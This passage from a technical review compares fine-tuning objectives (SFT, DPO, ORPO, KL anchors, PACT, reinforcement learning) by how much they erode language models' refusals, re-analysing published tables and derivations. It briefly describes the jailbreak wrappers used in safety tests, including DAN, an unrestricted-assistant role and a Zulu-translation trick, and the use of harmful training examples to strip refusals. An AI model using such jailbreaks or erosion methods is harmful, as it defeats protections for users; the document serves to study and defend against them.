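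They compared the main directions of different updates without altering the models. In the aligned models, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update. Part of the drift towards Wang and colleagues' danger directions may therefore be movement that any fine-tuning produces. Projecting a benign run onto directions from other benign runs would show how large that part is.

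These results are compatible with a small set of safety-critical weights. Wei and colleagues selected individual weights for their effect on refusals, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues tested the largest directions of change. Those directions could miss a component that affects refusals but contributes little to the total change. The experiments therefore count against defences that protect the main alignment directions, but they do not rule out every safety subspace.

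Ponkshe and colleagues found similar overlap in activations. Two sets of harmful prompts did not always share more directions with each other than with mathematics problems. A model could still distinguish the prompts, because activations for two groups of prompts can vary along the same directions but have different averages, which a later layer could use to separate them. The routing account requires only such a difference between harmful and harmless prompts, not a separate subspace for each.

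## Experiments that keep the data and change the objective

Researchers can isolate the effect of the objective by training copies of one model on the same examples with different losses. A lasting difference in refusals must then come from the loss, its settings or chance. Few experiments are this clean, because preference losses need rejected answers that SFT never uses, and researchers often change the learning-rate schedule along with the loss.

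### Six objectives on four tasks

In January 2026, Vennemeyer and colleagues published a broad comparison of this kind, covering SFT, DPO, ORPO, conditional fine-tuning, inoculation prompting, and SFT with a KL penalty. The tasks were GSM8K (school mathematics), engineering questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark, legal reasoning, and cybersecurity. Most results are for Llama 3.1 8B, with some for Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Qwen3 4B, and Qwen2.5 7B. Every run used the same LoRA settings and learning rate, and stopped after a fixed number of training tokens, from 25,000 to 800,000.

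The safety test used harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, wrapped in five jailbreak prompts. The simplest tells the model to begin its answer by cheerfully agreeing to help. DAN, short for "do anything now", asks the model to play a character without restrictions, and a third prompt gives it the role of an unrestricted assistant. The other two ask for a Wikipedia article on the harmful topic, or for a Zulu translation of the request followed by an answer. A classifier scored the results. The attack success rates (ASRs) therefore measure resistance to jailbreaks, which a model can partly lose while still refusing plain requests.

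Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the objectives hardly differed in safety up to 50,000 training tokens and diverged between 200,000 and 400,000. SFT and DPO became vulnerable fastest, and ORPO ended with the lowest attack success rate (ASR). After 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, ORPO had an ASR of 8.7% and a mathematics accuracy of 60.0%, while inoculation prompting had an ASR of 9.3% and an accuracy of 73.5%. They conclude that the objective matters little for safety in small training runs but becomes a primary cause of vulnerability in larger ones.

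The inoculation prompting result looks better than the ORPO result. ORPO's ASR is only 0.6 points lower, while its accuracy is 13.5 points lower.

The evidence from other models is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. At 25,000 tokens the results grouped by model, and at 400,000 they were only beginning to group by objective.

### The averages contradict the summary

The paper also gives each objective's ASR averaged over all training lengths and jailbreak prompts, with 95% confidence intervals. These are the percentages for Llama 3.1 8B.

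| Objective | GSM8K | SuperGPQA | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
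| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |

On GSM8K, SFT has the second-lowest ASR and the KL penalty has the highest. The difference is 3.0 points, with a margin of about 2.0 if the errors are independent. The summary implies the opposite, because if the two objectives start out alike and SFT then becomes vulnerable faster, SFT should have the higher average. The summary may be right for some jailbreak prompts and wrong for others, since the paper's main plot of ASR against training length covers only DAN. The table or the plots could also contain a mistake.

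On the other three tasks, the best and worst objectives are 0.5 to 1.6 points apart, and all the intervals overlap. Averaging over training lengths understates a difference that appears only late, but the table still does not support the statement that SFT and DPO are consistently more vulnerable, particularly on tasks with a single correct answer. The two tasks of that kind are GSM8K, where SFT has the second-lowest ASR, and SuperGPQA, where DPO does.

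The best evidence for an alternative to SFT is ORPO's 1.7-point advantage on GSM8K, which has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. But six objectives and four tasks allow 60 pairwise comparisons, so chance alone would produce a few differences this large. ORPO's attack success rate after 800,000 tokens was also higher than its average of 6.8%. If both figures cover the same jailbreak prompts, ORPO did not stop vulnerability from growing on this task.

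### Which objectives had the same data

The six objectives did not all use the same data. DPO and ORPO train on pairs of answers, and Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe responses among the rejected ones. If ORPO is safer than SFT, the reason may be this extra safety data, and adding refusals to the SFT data might have the same effect. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that ORPO can also weaken safety when its pairs favour unsafe answers.

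Inoculation prompting added requests for undesirable behaviour to half of the prompts. The GSM8K answers are correct solutions, so the model apparently learned to give a good answer despite a bad instruction. Resisting a jailbreak requires something similar, which could explain a lower ASR without any change to the loss.

Only two pairs of objectives share training material. SFT and SFT with a KL penalty used the same examples. The penalty made the model more vulnerable on GSM8K, and differences on the other tasks were within the margin of error. DPO and ORPO used the same kind of safe and unsafe pairs. ORPO's ASR was 2.3 points lower than DPO's on GSM8K, 0.6 points higher on SuperGPQA, and slightly lower on the remaining two tasks. The main difference between them is ORPO's likelihood term, because the DPO formula in the paper leaves out the reference model that DPO normally uses. The likelihood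 term may therefore have lowered ASR on GSM8K, which would be surprising if likelihood training is what erodes safety.

### A KL penalty of 0.001

The coefficients, which are listed in an appendix, matter more than the names of the objectives. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, and in the earlier derivation, a weight of 0.1 with the KL divergence in this order already gave almost the same optimum as SFT.

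The gradient can be checked in the same way. Suppose SFT has pushed the refusal opening "I" from a probability of 0.7 down to 0.001. For a token that is not in the example, the ratio of the anchor's upward pull to SFT's downward push is

$$\lambda\left[\log\frac{r_k}{p_k} + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)\right].$$

With λ = 0.001 and the probabilities used earlier, this is 0.001 × (6.55 + 2.28), or about 0.009. The anchor therefore cancels less than 1% of the push, assuming the program sums both terms over the tokens in the same way. The experiment compared SFT with a nearly identical objective, so it provides almost no evidence about anchors of ordinary strength.

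The term's small size also makes the apparent sign error in the printed formula less important. If the code contained the same error, training would have rewarded drift, which would fit the higher ASR on GSM8K. But such a small term should have little effect with either sign.

The two losses are nearly equal, which casts doubt on another finding. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured persona drift, the change in how often a model endorses statements typical of Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic people. On GSM8K, SFT clearly increased these endorsements at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, and inoculation prompting increased them about as much. ORPO and the KL penalty produced no measurable drift. A penalty with a weight of 0.001 seems too weak to prevent a change that SFT causes. Some other difference between the two training programs, such as how they average the loss, may be responsible.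 Running the KL program with the weight set to zero would test this, because it should reproduce the SFT result if the penalty alone explains the difference.

ORPO's contrastive term had a weight of 0.05, so it can strengthen the gradient on the preferred answer by at most 5%. It lowers the probability of the rejected answer with at most the same weight. The term could still affect safety, because nothing in the SFT loss acts on unsafe answers, and a small push in one direction can add up over many steps. It is less clear why so small a term would leave accuracy far below that of inoculation prompting.

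Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that they used only LoRA, medium-sized models and single-turn jailbreaks, and that their explanations are hypotheses. Testing only one coefficient for each objective is a more serious limitation. A study that raised the KL weight from zero in steps could show at what weight protection begins and what trade-offs it brings.

### Varying the strength of one constraint

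In 2024, Qi and colleagues ran an experiment closer to this design. They used the token-wise constrained loss, in which a larger β means a stronger constraint. Their standard setting constrains the first five tokens strongly and the rest weakly.

In the main comparison, the constrained loss appears to keep Llama 2 7B Chat much safer than SFT does, with a small loss in task performance. After training on dialogue summaries, the attack success rate was 3.2% with the constrained loss and 23.4% with SFT. But the constrained runs also used a ten-step learning-rate warm-up, and the SFT runs did not.

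An appendix separates the two changes. Each cell gives the ASR in per cent, followed by the task score in brackets. The ASR before training was 1.5%.

| Training data | SFT | SFT with warm-up | Constrained | Constrained with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 (51.7) | 3.8 (51.9) | 23.1 (50.2) | 3.2 (50.1) |
| Database queries | 15.4 (99.1) | 3.3 (99.1) | 2.0 (98.6) | 3.2 (98.5) |
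| GSM8K | 3.3 (41.7) | 2.9 (41.6) | 3.1 (37.2) | 2.0 (37.4) |

For the summaries, the warm-up alone gave almost all of the protection, and the constrained loss gave none without it. For the database queries, either change alone was enough. On GSM8K there was little erosion to prevent. When both losses have a warm-up, the constrained loss lowers the ASR by at most 0.9 points, or three of the 330 test prompts. It also lowers GSM8K accuracy by 4.2 points, about a quarter of what SFT adds to the original 25.5%.

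With 100 harmful examples, by contrast, the warm-up alone gave no protection, while the constrained loss prevented most of the damage even without the warm-up. Qi and colleagues attribute most of the safety improvement to their objective rather than the warm-up, but this is true only for harmful examples. On benign data, the warm-up alone worked about as well as the constrained loss.

They also trained Llama 2 with the same β at every position. The first row is SFT with the warm-up, which the constrained loss reduces to as β approaches zero, and the last row is their standard setting.

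| β | ASR after harmful examples | ASR after summaries | Summary score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with warm-up | 89.4% | 3.8% | 51.9 | 41.6% |
| 0.1 | 86.2% | 3.9% | 51.7 | 39.4% |
| 0.5 | 7.2% | 3.5% | 49.8 | 34.8% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 42.5 | 2.1% |
| 0.5, then 2, then 0.1 | 4.6% | 3.2% | 50.1 | 37.4% |

At β = 0.1 the results are close to those of SFT, as expected near the likelihood limit. The objective offered almost no protection against harmful data, even though it contained a reference model. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the ASR by 79 points. At β = 2 the model complied with almost no harmful requests, but its GSM8K accuracy dropped far below the 25.5% it had before training.

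The standard setting is better than a uniform β of 0.5 on every measure in the table. This supports concentrating the constraint on the opening tokens, though the comparison covers only one model and three alternatives.

In the same study, plain SFT barely eroded Gemma 7B's refusals. Its ASR was 1.8% before training, and 2.0%, 2.8% and 2.9% after SFT on the summaries, the queries and GSM8K. The constrained loss gave 2.4%, 2.4% and 1.7%, and did not lower GSM8K accuracy. Because SFT caused so little erosion, the benign runs on Gemma cannot show whether the constrained loss protects refusals. Gemma's learning rate was a quarter of Llama's, which may be why its refusals survived. But after training on harmful examples, Gemma's ASR was 81.6% with SFT and 1.9% with the constrained loss.

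### Anchoring only the safety tokens

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) chooses tokens by their identity instead of their position. Its method, PACT, first finds "safety tokens", the tokens to which the aligned model gives the most extra probability, on average, compared with its pretrained base. It measures this by feeding both models harmful prompts and the aligned model's own answers. The top ten for Qwen2.5 7B include "I", "cannot", "but", "assistant" and a comma.

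To test whether these tokens matter, Wang and colleagues changed the logits of the top 50 while the pretrained Qwen model was answering harmful prompts. Adding 5 to each logit cut the ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%, whereas doing the same to random tokens gave 35.0%. Banning the safety tokens raised the ASR by only eight points, to 41.5%. The ban is the more informative test, because adding 5 to a logit multiplies the token's odds by about 150, which may have made some of the safe answers too garbled to be harmful.

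PACT adds a KL penalty, weighted by 3, to the SFT loss and computes it over safety tokens only. Tokens that more strongly distinguish the aligned model from its base get a larger share of the target distribution. Because this target differs from the reference model's distribution, the penalty acts from the first training step, unlike an ordinary KL anchor.

If the program rescales both distributions to add up to 1, as the description suggests, a penalty restricted to safety tokens doesn't change when their probabilities all fall by the same factor. Suppose "I" and "cannot" are the only safety tokens and have equal weights. If their probabilities fall from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.06 and 0.02, their shares of the total are still 75% and 25%, so the penalty stays the same even though their combined probability has dropped from 80% to 8%. In the experiments, the logits of the safety tokens still declined,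 but they stayed much closer to their original values than under SFT, which the penalty alone does not fully explain.

### PACT on harmful and harmless data

In most of the experiments, 500 of the 5,000 training examples were harmful requests with compliant answers, and the rest came from an ordinary task. Wang and colleagues compared PACT with SFT, the constrained loss of Qi and colleagues, and two methods that restrict changes to the weights, Safe LoRA and AsFT. Safe LoRA projects the update onto directions associated with alignment. AsFT (unrelated to ASFT) penalises weight changes that lead away from alignment.

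The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Each cell gives task accuracy, followed by the ASR on HarmBench. AG News is a collection of news articles that the model sorts by topic.

| Method | GSM8K, 10% harmful | AG News, 10% harmful | AG News, no harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.6 / 7.0 | 83.2 / 7.0 | 83.2 / 7.0 |
| SFT | 81.7 / 94.5 | 89.9 / 95.0 | 90.9 / 8.0 |
| Constrained loss | 56.0 / 80.0 | 89.3 / 45.5 | 90.2 / 7.5 |
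| Safe LoRA | 73.7 / 44.5 | 91.1 / 95.0 | 89.2 / 8.0 |
| AsFT | 80.5 / 48.0 | 89.1 / 70.5 | 91.3 / 9.0 |
| PACT | 80.9 / 29.5 | 89.1 / 13.5 | 88.6 / 6.0 |

When the training data included harmful examples, PACT had by far the lowest ASR and kept nearly all its accuracy. It also worked on three other models trained on GSM8K with 10% harmful data. The ASR was 0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 4% for Llama 3.2 1B and 14.5% for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 77% to 87% after SFT. The other methods' results varied widely between models. AsFT, for example, had an ASR of 7% on the smaller Llama and 95% on the larger one.

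Llama 3.1 had an ASR of 9.5% before training, so PACT made it refuse more than it originally did. This is consistent with PACT's training target, which favours tokens typical of refusals. Neither ASR nor accuracy on mathematics measures whether the model also began to refuse harmless requests.

The last column of the table is the only test of benign fine-tuning, and there SFT raised the ASR by one point. On StrongREJECT, SFT slightly lowered the ASR. The dataset therefore created almost no risk for PACT to reduce, so PACT's slightly lower ASR is weak evidence that it reduces risks from fine-tuning itself, as Wang and colleagues suggest. PACT's accuracy was also 2.3 points below that of SFT, a loss of about 30% of the improvement from training. The task was sorting articles, and earlier work found many classification examples like these among the least risky in Dolly. Dolly's open-ended questions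 would be a better test.

A further experiment adds PACT's components one at a time, again on AG News with 10% harmful data. An ordinary KL penalty over the whole vocabulary gave an ASR of 73.0% on HarmBench. Restricting the penalty to safety tokens lowered the ASR to 69.0%, and weighting those tokens lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from mixing in the reference model's predictions for the same training answer without the user's prompt. This correction is needed because, when a training answer is harmful, the reference model predicts each next token after a harmful beginning, where its tendency to refuse is weak. The final component, which fades out the correction later in the answer, raised the ASR to 13.5% and accuracy by 0.4 points.

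Most of PACT's advantage thus comes from a correction for harmful training examples, which benign data do not contain. The experiments are also unusually favourable to the anchor, because one training prompt in ten is harmful and the penalty therefore acts directly on the kind of prompt where refusals matter. In fine-tuning on news articles alone, the penalty could affect responses to harmful prompts only through the shared weights.

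The comparison also covers the 2024 constrained loss under longer training. That loss had held Llama 2 to an ASR of 4.6% after training on 100 harmful examples, but in the new experiments it left Qwen at 80.0% and Llama 3.1 at 78.5% with GSM8K. Qi and colleagues trained on harmful examples for about 50 steps, while three passes over 5,000 examples in batches of two take 7,500 steps. The constrained loss slows learning without stopping it, so its protection should weaken as training continues. Longer training is only a likely explanation for the higher ASRs, because the models, benchmarks and use of LoRA also differ.

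### Objectives built for accuracy and stability

ASFT and Proximal SFT are designed to improve accuracy and make training more stable. Both limit how far a model moves from an earlier copy, which might also protect refusals, but neither paper measures refusal of harmful requests.

Zhu, Su and colleagues tested ASFT on medicine, mathematics and programming. They started from pretrained models, which have no reliable refusals to lose. ASFT kept KL divergence low during medical training, but that doesn't imply it would be low on requests for weapons. The researchers note that they did not systematically study which behaviours a model might lose under ASFT.

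The evidence for Proximal SFT is slightly more relevant to the question. Zhu, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two instruction-following models on mathematics and tested abilities that the training data did not cover. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, along with scores on the instruction-following test IFEval and on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.5.

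| Training | Qwen2.5 7B: mathematics | IFEval | TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B: mathematics | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 73.9 | 66.1 | 20.1 | 78.1 | 55.1 |
| SFT | 48.0 | 54.4 | 63.1 | 36.8 | 33.5 | 67.1 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 47.1 | 55.4 | 61.3 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 67.0 |
| Proximal SFT | 47.0 | 73.0 | 67.2 | 35.9 | 69.8 | 68.7 |

Instruction following is like refusal in that the mathematics data neither taught nor tested it. SFT damaged it badly, and a KL penalty 500 times as heavy as the one in the January 2026 comparison preserved almost none of it, as one would expect when the penalty compares the models only on mathematical answers. Proximal SFT also uses only those answers, but it kept most of the ability in both models. A lower learning rate could achieve much of the same effect with ordinary SFT, as the earlier results for Qwen showed, so the size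 of the updates may matter more than the form of the loss.

Refusals may not follow the same pattern. Every kind of fine-tuning improved Llama's performance on TruthfulQA, which shows that a single run can improve some abilities outside the training data while making others worse.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues also describe experiments on "human alignment", but these measure helpfulness. They fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen3 4B model on preferred answers from a general feedback dataset, using either SFT or Proximal SFT, and then applied DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge compares answers to ordinary requests, the model won 23.3% of comparisons with Proximal SFT as the first stage and 17.0% with SFT. A model could score well on this test and still comply with harmful requests.

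### What an anchor costs

The reduction in task performance depends on how much the model has to change. Zhu, Su and colleagues included SFT with a KL penalty among their baselines. The scores are averages, in per cent.

| Training examples | Medicine: SFT | Medicine: SFT with KL | Mathematics: SFT | Mathematics: SFT with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| 10,000 | 33.4 | 31.0 | 16.7 | 16.8 |
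| 30,000 | 36.0 | 31.3 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| 100,000 | 35.7 | 31.9 | 19.2 | 19.2 |

The penalty removed nearly all of the improvement in medicine at every data size, but lowered scores in mathematics by at most 1.3 points. The medical experiments used Llama 2, which had to learn new facts, while the mathematical ones used a Qwen model that already had strong mathematical abilities. Anchoring a model to a reference directly hinders learning new facts, because they require high probabilities for tokens to which the reference assigns low probability. But the model and the task changed together, so the table cannot show which change caused the difference.

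Zhu, Su and colleagues tried both orders of the KL divergence in ASFT, and KL(reference ‖ model) gave the higher medical accuracy. Accuracy was highest with a penalty weight of around 0.1 and lower with weaker or stronger penalties. The best weight for keeping refusals could be quite different.

An anchor also needs the reference model's predictions during training. For Llama 2 7B, full ASFT used 88.0 GB of memory, compared with 39.0 GB for SFT, and took about 24% longer. LoRA avoids most of the extra memory because switching off the trained correction restores the reference model, so one copy can supply both sets of predictions. ASFT with LoRA used 40.7 GB and took 13% longer than SFT. It averaged 39.5% on the medical tests, compared with 42.0% for full ASFT. Wang, Sun and colleagues report that Anchored Learning, which trains towards a moving mixture of two models, typically needs 1.5 to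 2 times the resources of SFT. Their tests of retained ability cover knowledge, reasoning and programming, so they don't measure whether the extra computation helps preserve refusals either.

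## Comparisons of supervised and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can keep a model close to its starting point even without an anchor. It is usually on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers sampled from its current distribution, so training seldom pushes it toward text it would be very unlikely to write. SFT trains on fixed answers, often written by people or another model. If this difference explains why SFT damages other abilities, the damage comes from the source of the answers, not the likelihood loss.

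### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Suppose a checker marks each sampled answer right or wrong, and training uses only the right ones. If $S$ is the set of correct answers, the accepted answers follow the distribution

$$q(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(S)} \qquad (y \in S).$$

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, of all distributions $q$ that are always correct, the closest to the model π in KL($q$ ‖ π) is the model's own distribution conditioned on the set $S$ of correct answers. Its divergence from the model is $-\log \pi(S)$. In the earlier problem with two correct solutions, the model gave A a probability of 0.08 and B a probability of 0.02, so the conditioned distribution is 80% A and 20% B, with a divergence of $-\log 0.1 = 2.30$. A model trained to this distribution and a model trained by SFT on a demonstration of B both solve the problem every time, but the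 SFT model has a larger divergence of $-\log 0.02 = 3.91$.

With a reward of 1 or 0, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla\,\pi(S) = \pi(S)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

When the reward is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for all others, the policy gradient is the likelihood gradient on the accepted answers, multiplied by the success rate. Each step of this kind of reinforcement learning is therefore a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) step on data that change with the model.

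Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that training converges to the closest distribution that is always correct. The proof assumes that each round fits its accepted answers almost exactly, and that the model family meets a geometric condition that neural networks generally don't. Ordinary gradient steps can lead to a different distribution. If A, B and the wrong answers have one adjustable logit each, the logit of A rises faster because A is already more probable. When the success rate reaches 90%, A has a probability of about 87% and B about 3%. In the limit only A remains, and the divergence from the starting distribution is 2.53, which is still much smaller than if only B remained.

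### RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. Their reinforcement learning used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, and they used GRPO for the language model. The SFT answers came from other models, such as DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They trained dozens of models at different settings and compared them at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on older tasks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially. The language models' older tasks were six general benchmarks, none of which measures refusals.

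To look for a cause, they trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only on the digits to tell even from odd. Any even digit was a correct label for an even image, but in one SFT run every even image had the label 0. The starting network had learned to choose among the five even digits at random. If it gives each a probability of 0.2, always answering 0 requires a divergence of $-\log 0.2 = 1.61$ from the starting network, while labels drawn from its own distribution require none and are just as accurate.

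KL(base ‖ model), measured on the digits, predicted how much accuracy the network lost on clothing. A single quadratic curve fitted the results from both SFT and reinforcement learning with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of weight change. For the language models, the R² for KL was 0.71.

SFT on labels drawn from the distribution that solves the digit task with the smallest KL divergence caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on data generated by a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. On this task, changing only the labels and keeping the same likelihood loss was enough to remove SFT's disadvantage.

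The chemistry task gave similar evidence at a larger scale. SFT on correct answers sampled from the model preserved older abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, a preference loss that also trains against incorrect answers, caused about as much forgetting as SFT when both used fixed answers. Training against incorrect answers therefore did not explain the advantage of reinforcement learning.

The KL divergence may be a symptom of forgetting rather than its cause. If it were the cause, penalizing it should reduce forgetting, but in the mathematics experiments by Zhu, Xie and colleagues, a KL penalty preserved almost none of the ability to follow instructions that SFT destroyed. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know the mechanism by which a larger shift on the new task disrupts older knowledge.

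### Retaining by Doing

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on four Llama and Qwen models. The new tasks were instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. SFT used correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the two larger models' gain on the new task and average drop on the others, in percentage points.

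| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

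The drop is an average over two safety test sets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, as well as tests of mathematics and other abilities, so it doesn't isolate refusals. Some of the damage was very general. After SFT on Countdown, Llama's win rate on a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to 0%. A model in that state may fail a safety test for reasons unrelated to its tendency to refuse.

GRPO normally includes a KL penalty. Removing it made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama was trained on instruction following, so the penalty was not the main reason for GRPO's low forgetting.

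The link between KL divergence and forgetting was much weaker than in the earlier study. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52, so a straight-line fit explains about 27% of the variation. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 34.9 and a drop of 0.9 points, while SFT on the model's own answers to knowledge questions produced a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points. Comparing divergences across tasks is imprecise, because a divergence summed over an answer tends to grow with the answer's length. But a higher divergence also came with a smaller drop within the knowledge-question task, where SFT on the larger model's answers gave the same Qwen model a divergence of 9.2 and a drop of 11.9 points.

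The result of this self-generated SFT is the hardest to reconcile with "RL's Razor". Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model and kept the correct ones. Those answers follow the distribution $q$ above, which should be the safest possible target. Yet the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points after training on its own answers to the knowledge questions.

A likely reason is that the answers stayed fixed while the model changed. The average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over answers sampled from the current model is zero, so once every sampled answer is correct, the updates from fresh samples average to zero. Training on a fixed set of samples keeps changing the model until it has memorised them. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass over the data, SFT reached about the same accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting.

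One explanation for why supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning differ in how much they forget is the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimises KL(target ‖ model), which spreads the model's probability over everything in the target, while reinforcement learning minimises KL(model ‖ target) and can move one part of the distribution while leaving the rest in place. In a simulation where the model was a single bell curve, the SFT version forgot slightly less than the reinforcement-learning version. With two curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, the SFT version forgot more, but it used a learning rate 15 times as high because it did not learn the new task at the lower rate. The reinforcement-learning version also began to forget when the new task lay further from the model's starting distribution.

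### Replication with smaller updates

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026) re-examined the case where Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting, Llama 3.1 8B trained on knowledge questions. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO on the new task and caused essentially no loss in general abilities. The same two safety sets were again included in the average used to measure those abilities.

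They found a similar trade-off in tool use with Qwen2.5 7B. The settings with the best tool-use score caused severe forgetting, while gentler settings scored 1.03 points lower on the task but kept 9.27 points more of the older abilities. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but found it could not reach the same performance on the new task. Smaller batches may explain the different outcome, since they allow more updates per pass over the data.

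Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model is given the example answer and guides the model's own attempts. It worked across a wider range of settings than SFT but could also cause severe forgetting. Severe forgetting can therefore occur even with on-policy training, and does not always follow from training on another model's answers.

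### Forgetting caused by style

The answers "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct for 2 + 2, but SFT also teaches the model which wording its teacher prefers. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that learning this preference can cause errors on an earlier task even if every training answer is correct.

In their model, a prompt is a vector $x$, and the sign of $u \cdot x$ for a fixed direction $u$ decides which of two answers is correct. Each answer has $M$ wordings, and each wording has its own weights. These weights split into an average for the answer and a style part $\beta_a$ for the wording. With $\Delta\alpha$ for the difference between the two averages, the model gives the second answer when

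$$\Delta\alpha\cdot x + \max_{a\in A_1}\beta_a\cdot x - \max_{a\in A_0}\beta_a\cdot x > 0,$$

where $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the wordings of the first and second answers. If all wordings of an answer start out equally probable, reinforcement learning updates them identically, because they all earn the same reward. The style parts then remain zero. In SFT, the average change in the style part of a wording in $A_1$ is

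$$\eta\left(\rho(a)-\frac{1}{M}\right)\left(\frac{\mu}{2}+\frac{u}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\right),$$

where ρ(a) is the share of the teacher's answers that use this wording and μ is the task's average prompt.

Suppose each answer has two wordings, and the teacher uses one wording of the second answer 90% of the time but both wordings of the first equally often. Before training, $\Delta\alpha = u$ and the model has no style preferences. Take a prompt with $u \cdot x = -0.1$ and $\mu \cdot x = 2$, for which the first answer is correct. After one average SFT step with η = 0.5, the first term of the decision rule is about −0.11, but the teacher's more frequent wording adds 0.19, so the model now wrongly gives the second answer.

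The result holds only if the new task's average prompt differs from zero and the teacher's preference is stronger for one answer than for the other. Liang and colleagues also show that the errors disappear if SFT continues long enough with small steps. Real language models start with strong preferences among wordings, which reinforcement learning could amplify, as it does the preference for A over B above. Still, the theory fits the earlier finding that lightly rewriting human-written training answers lowered GPT-4o's misalignment scores.

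Their model also suggests a limit to what on-policy training can protect. SFT and reinforcement learning push the choice between the two answers, as opposed to their wording, in the same direction. For that choice, the reinforcement-learning gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by the probability of the correct answer. The same relation holds in the earlier toy model with one shared logit, which refused a benign prompt 1% of the time. The SFT gradient there is 0.01. If answering earns a reward of 1 and refusing earns 0, the reinforcement-learning gradient is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so both methods would erode refusals on the harmful prompt at almost the same rate.

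### A bound on changes in safety

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) directly studied safety under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics or coding problem. The training objective included a penalty of β · KL(model ‖ reference).

Their theory groups the answers to a prompt into paths. The reference model takes path $r$ with probability $p(r)$, and that path leads to a correct answer with probability $g(r)$ and a safe one with probability $s(r)$. The best policy under the penalised reward is

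$$p^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,w(r)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta},$$

with the expectation taken under the reference model. Averaging $s$ over the new policy gives

$$\mathbb{E}^*[s] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s\,w]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} = \mathbb{E}[s] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

The theorem gives the size of the last term as an upper bound on the change in safety, but the proof shows that the two are equal. If safety and success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

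The conclusion depends almost entirely on that assumption. Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, refusing never earns a reward, and complying earns one 1% of the time. With β = 0.001, the value for the paper's 32-billion-parameter model, the optimum multiplies the odds of complying by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the refusal rate falls to 0.09%. If complying earned a reward only 0.1% of the time, the refusal rate would still fall, to 87%. With β = 0.0001, the value for the smaller models, that 0.1% reward rate would be enough to reduce refusals to 0.09%.

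Cho and colleagues give a second bound for cases where independence fails:

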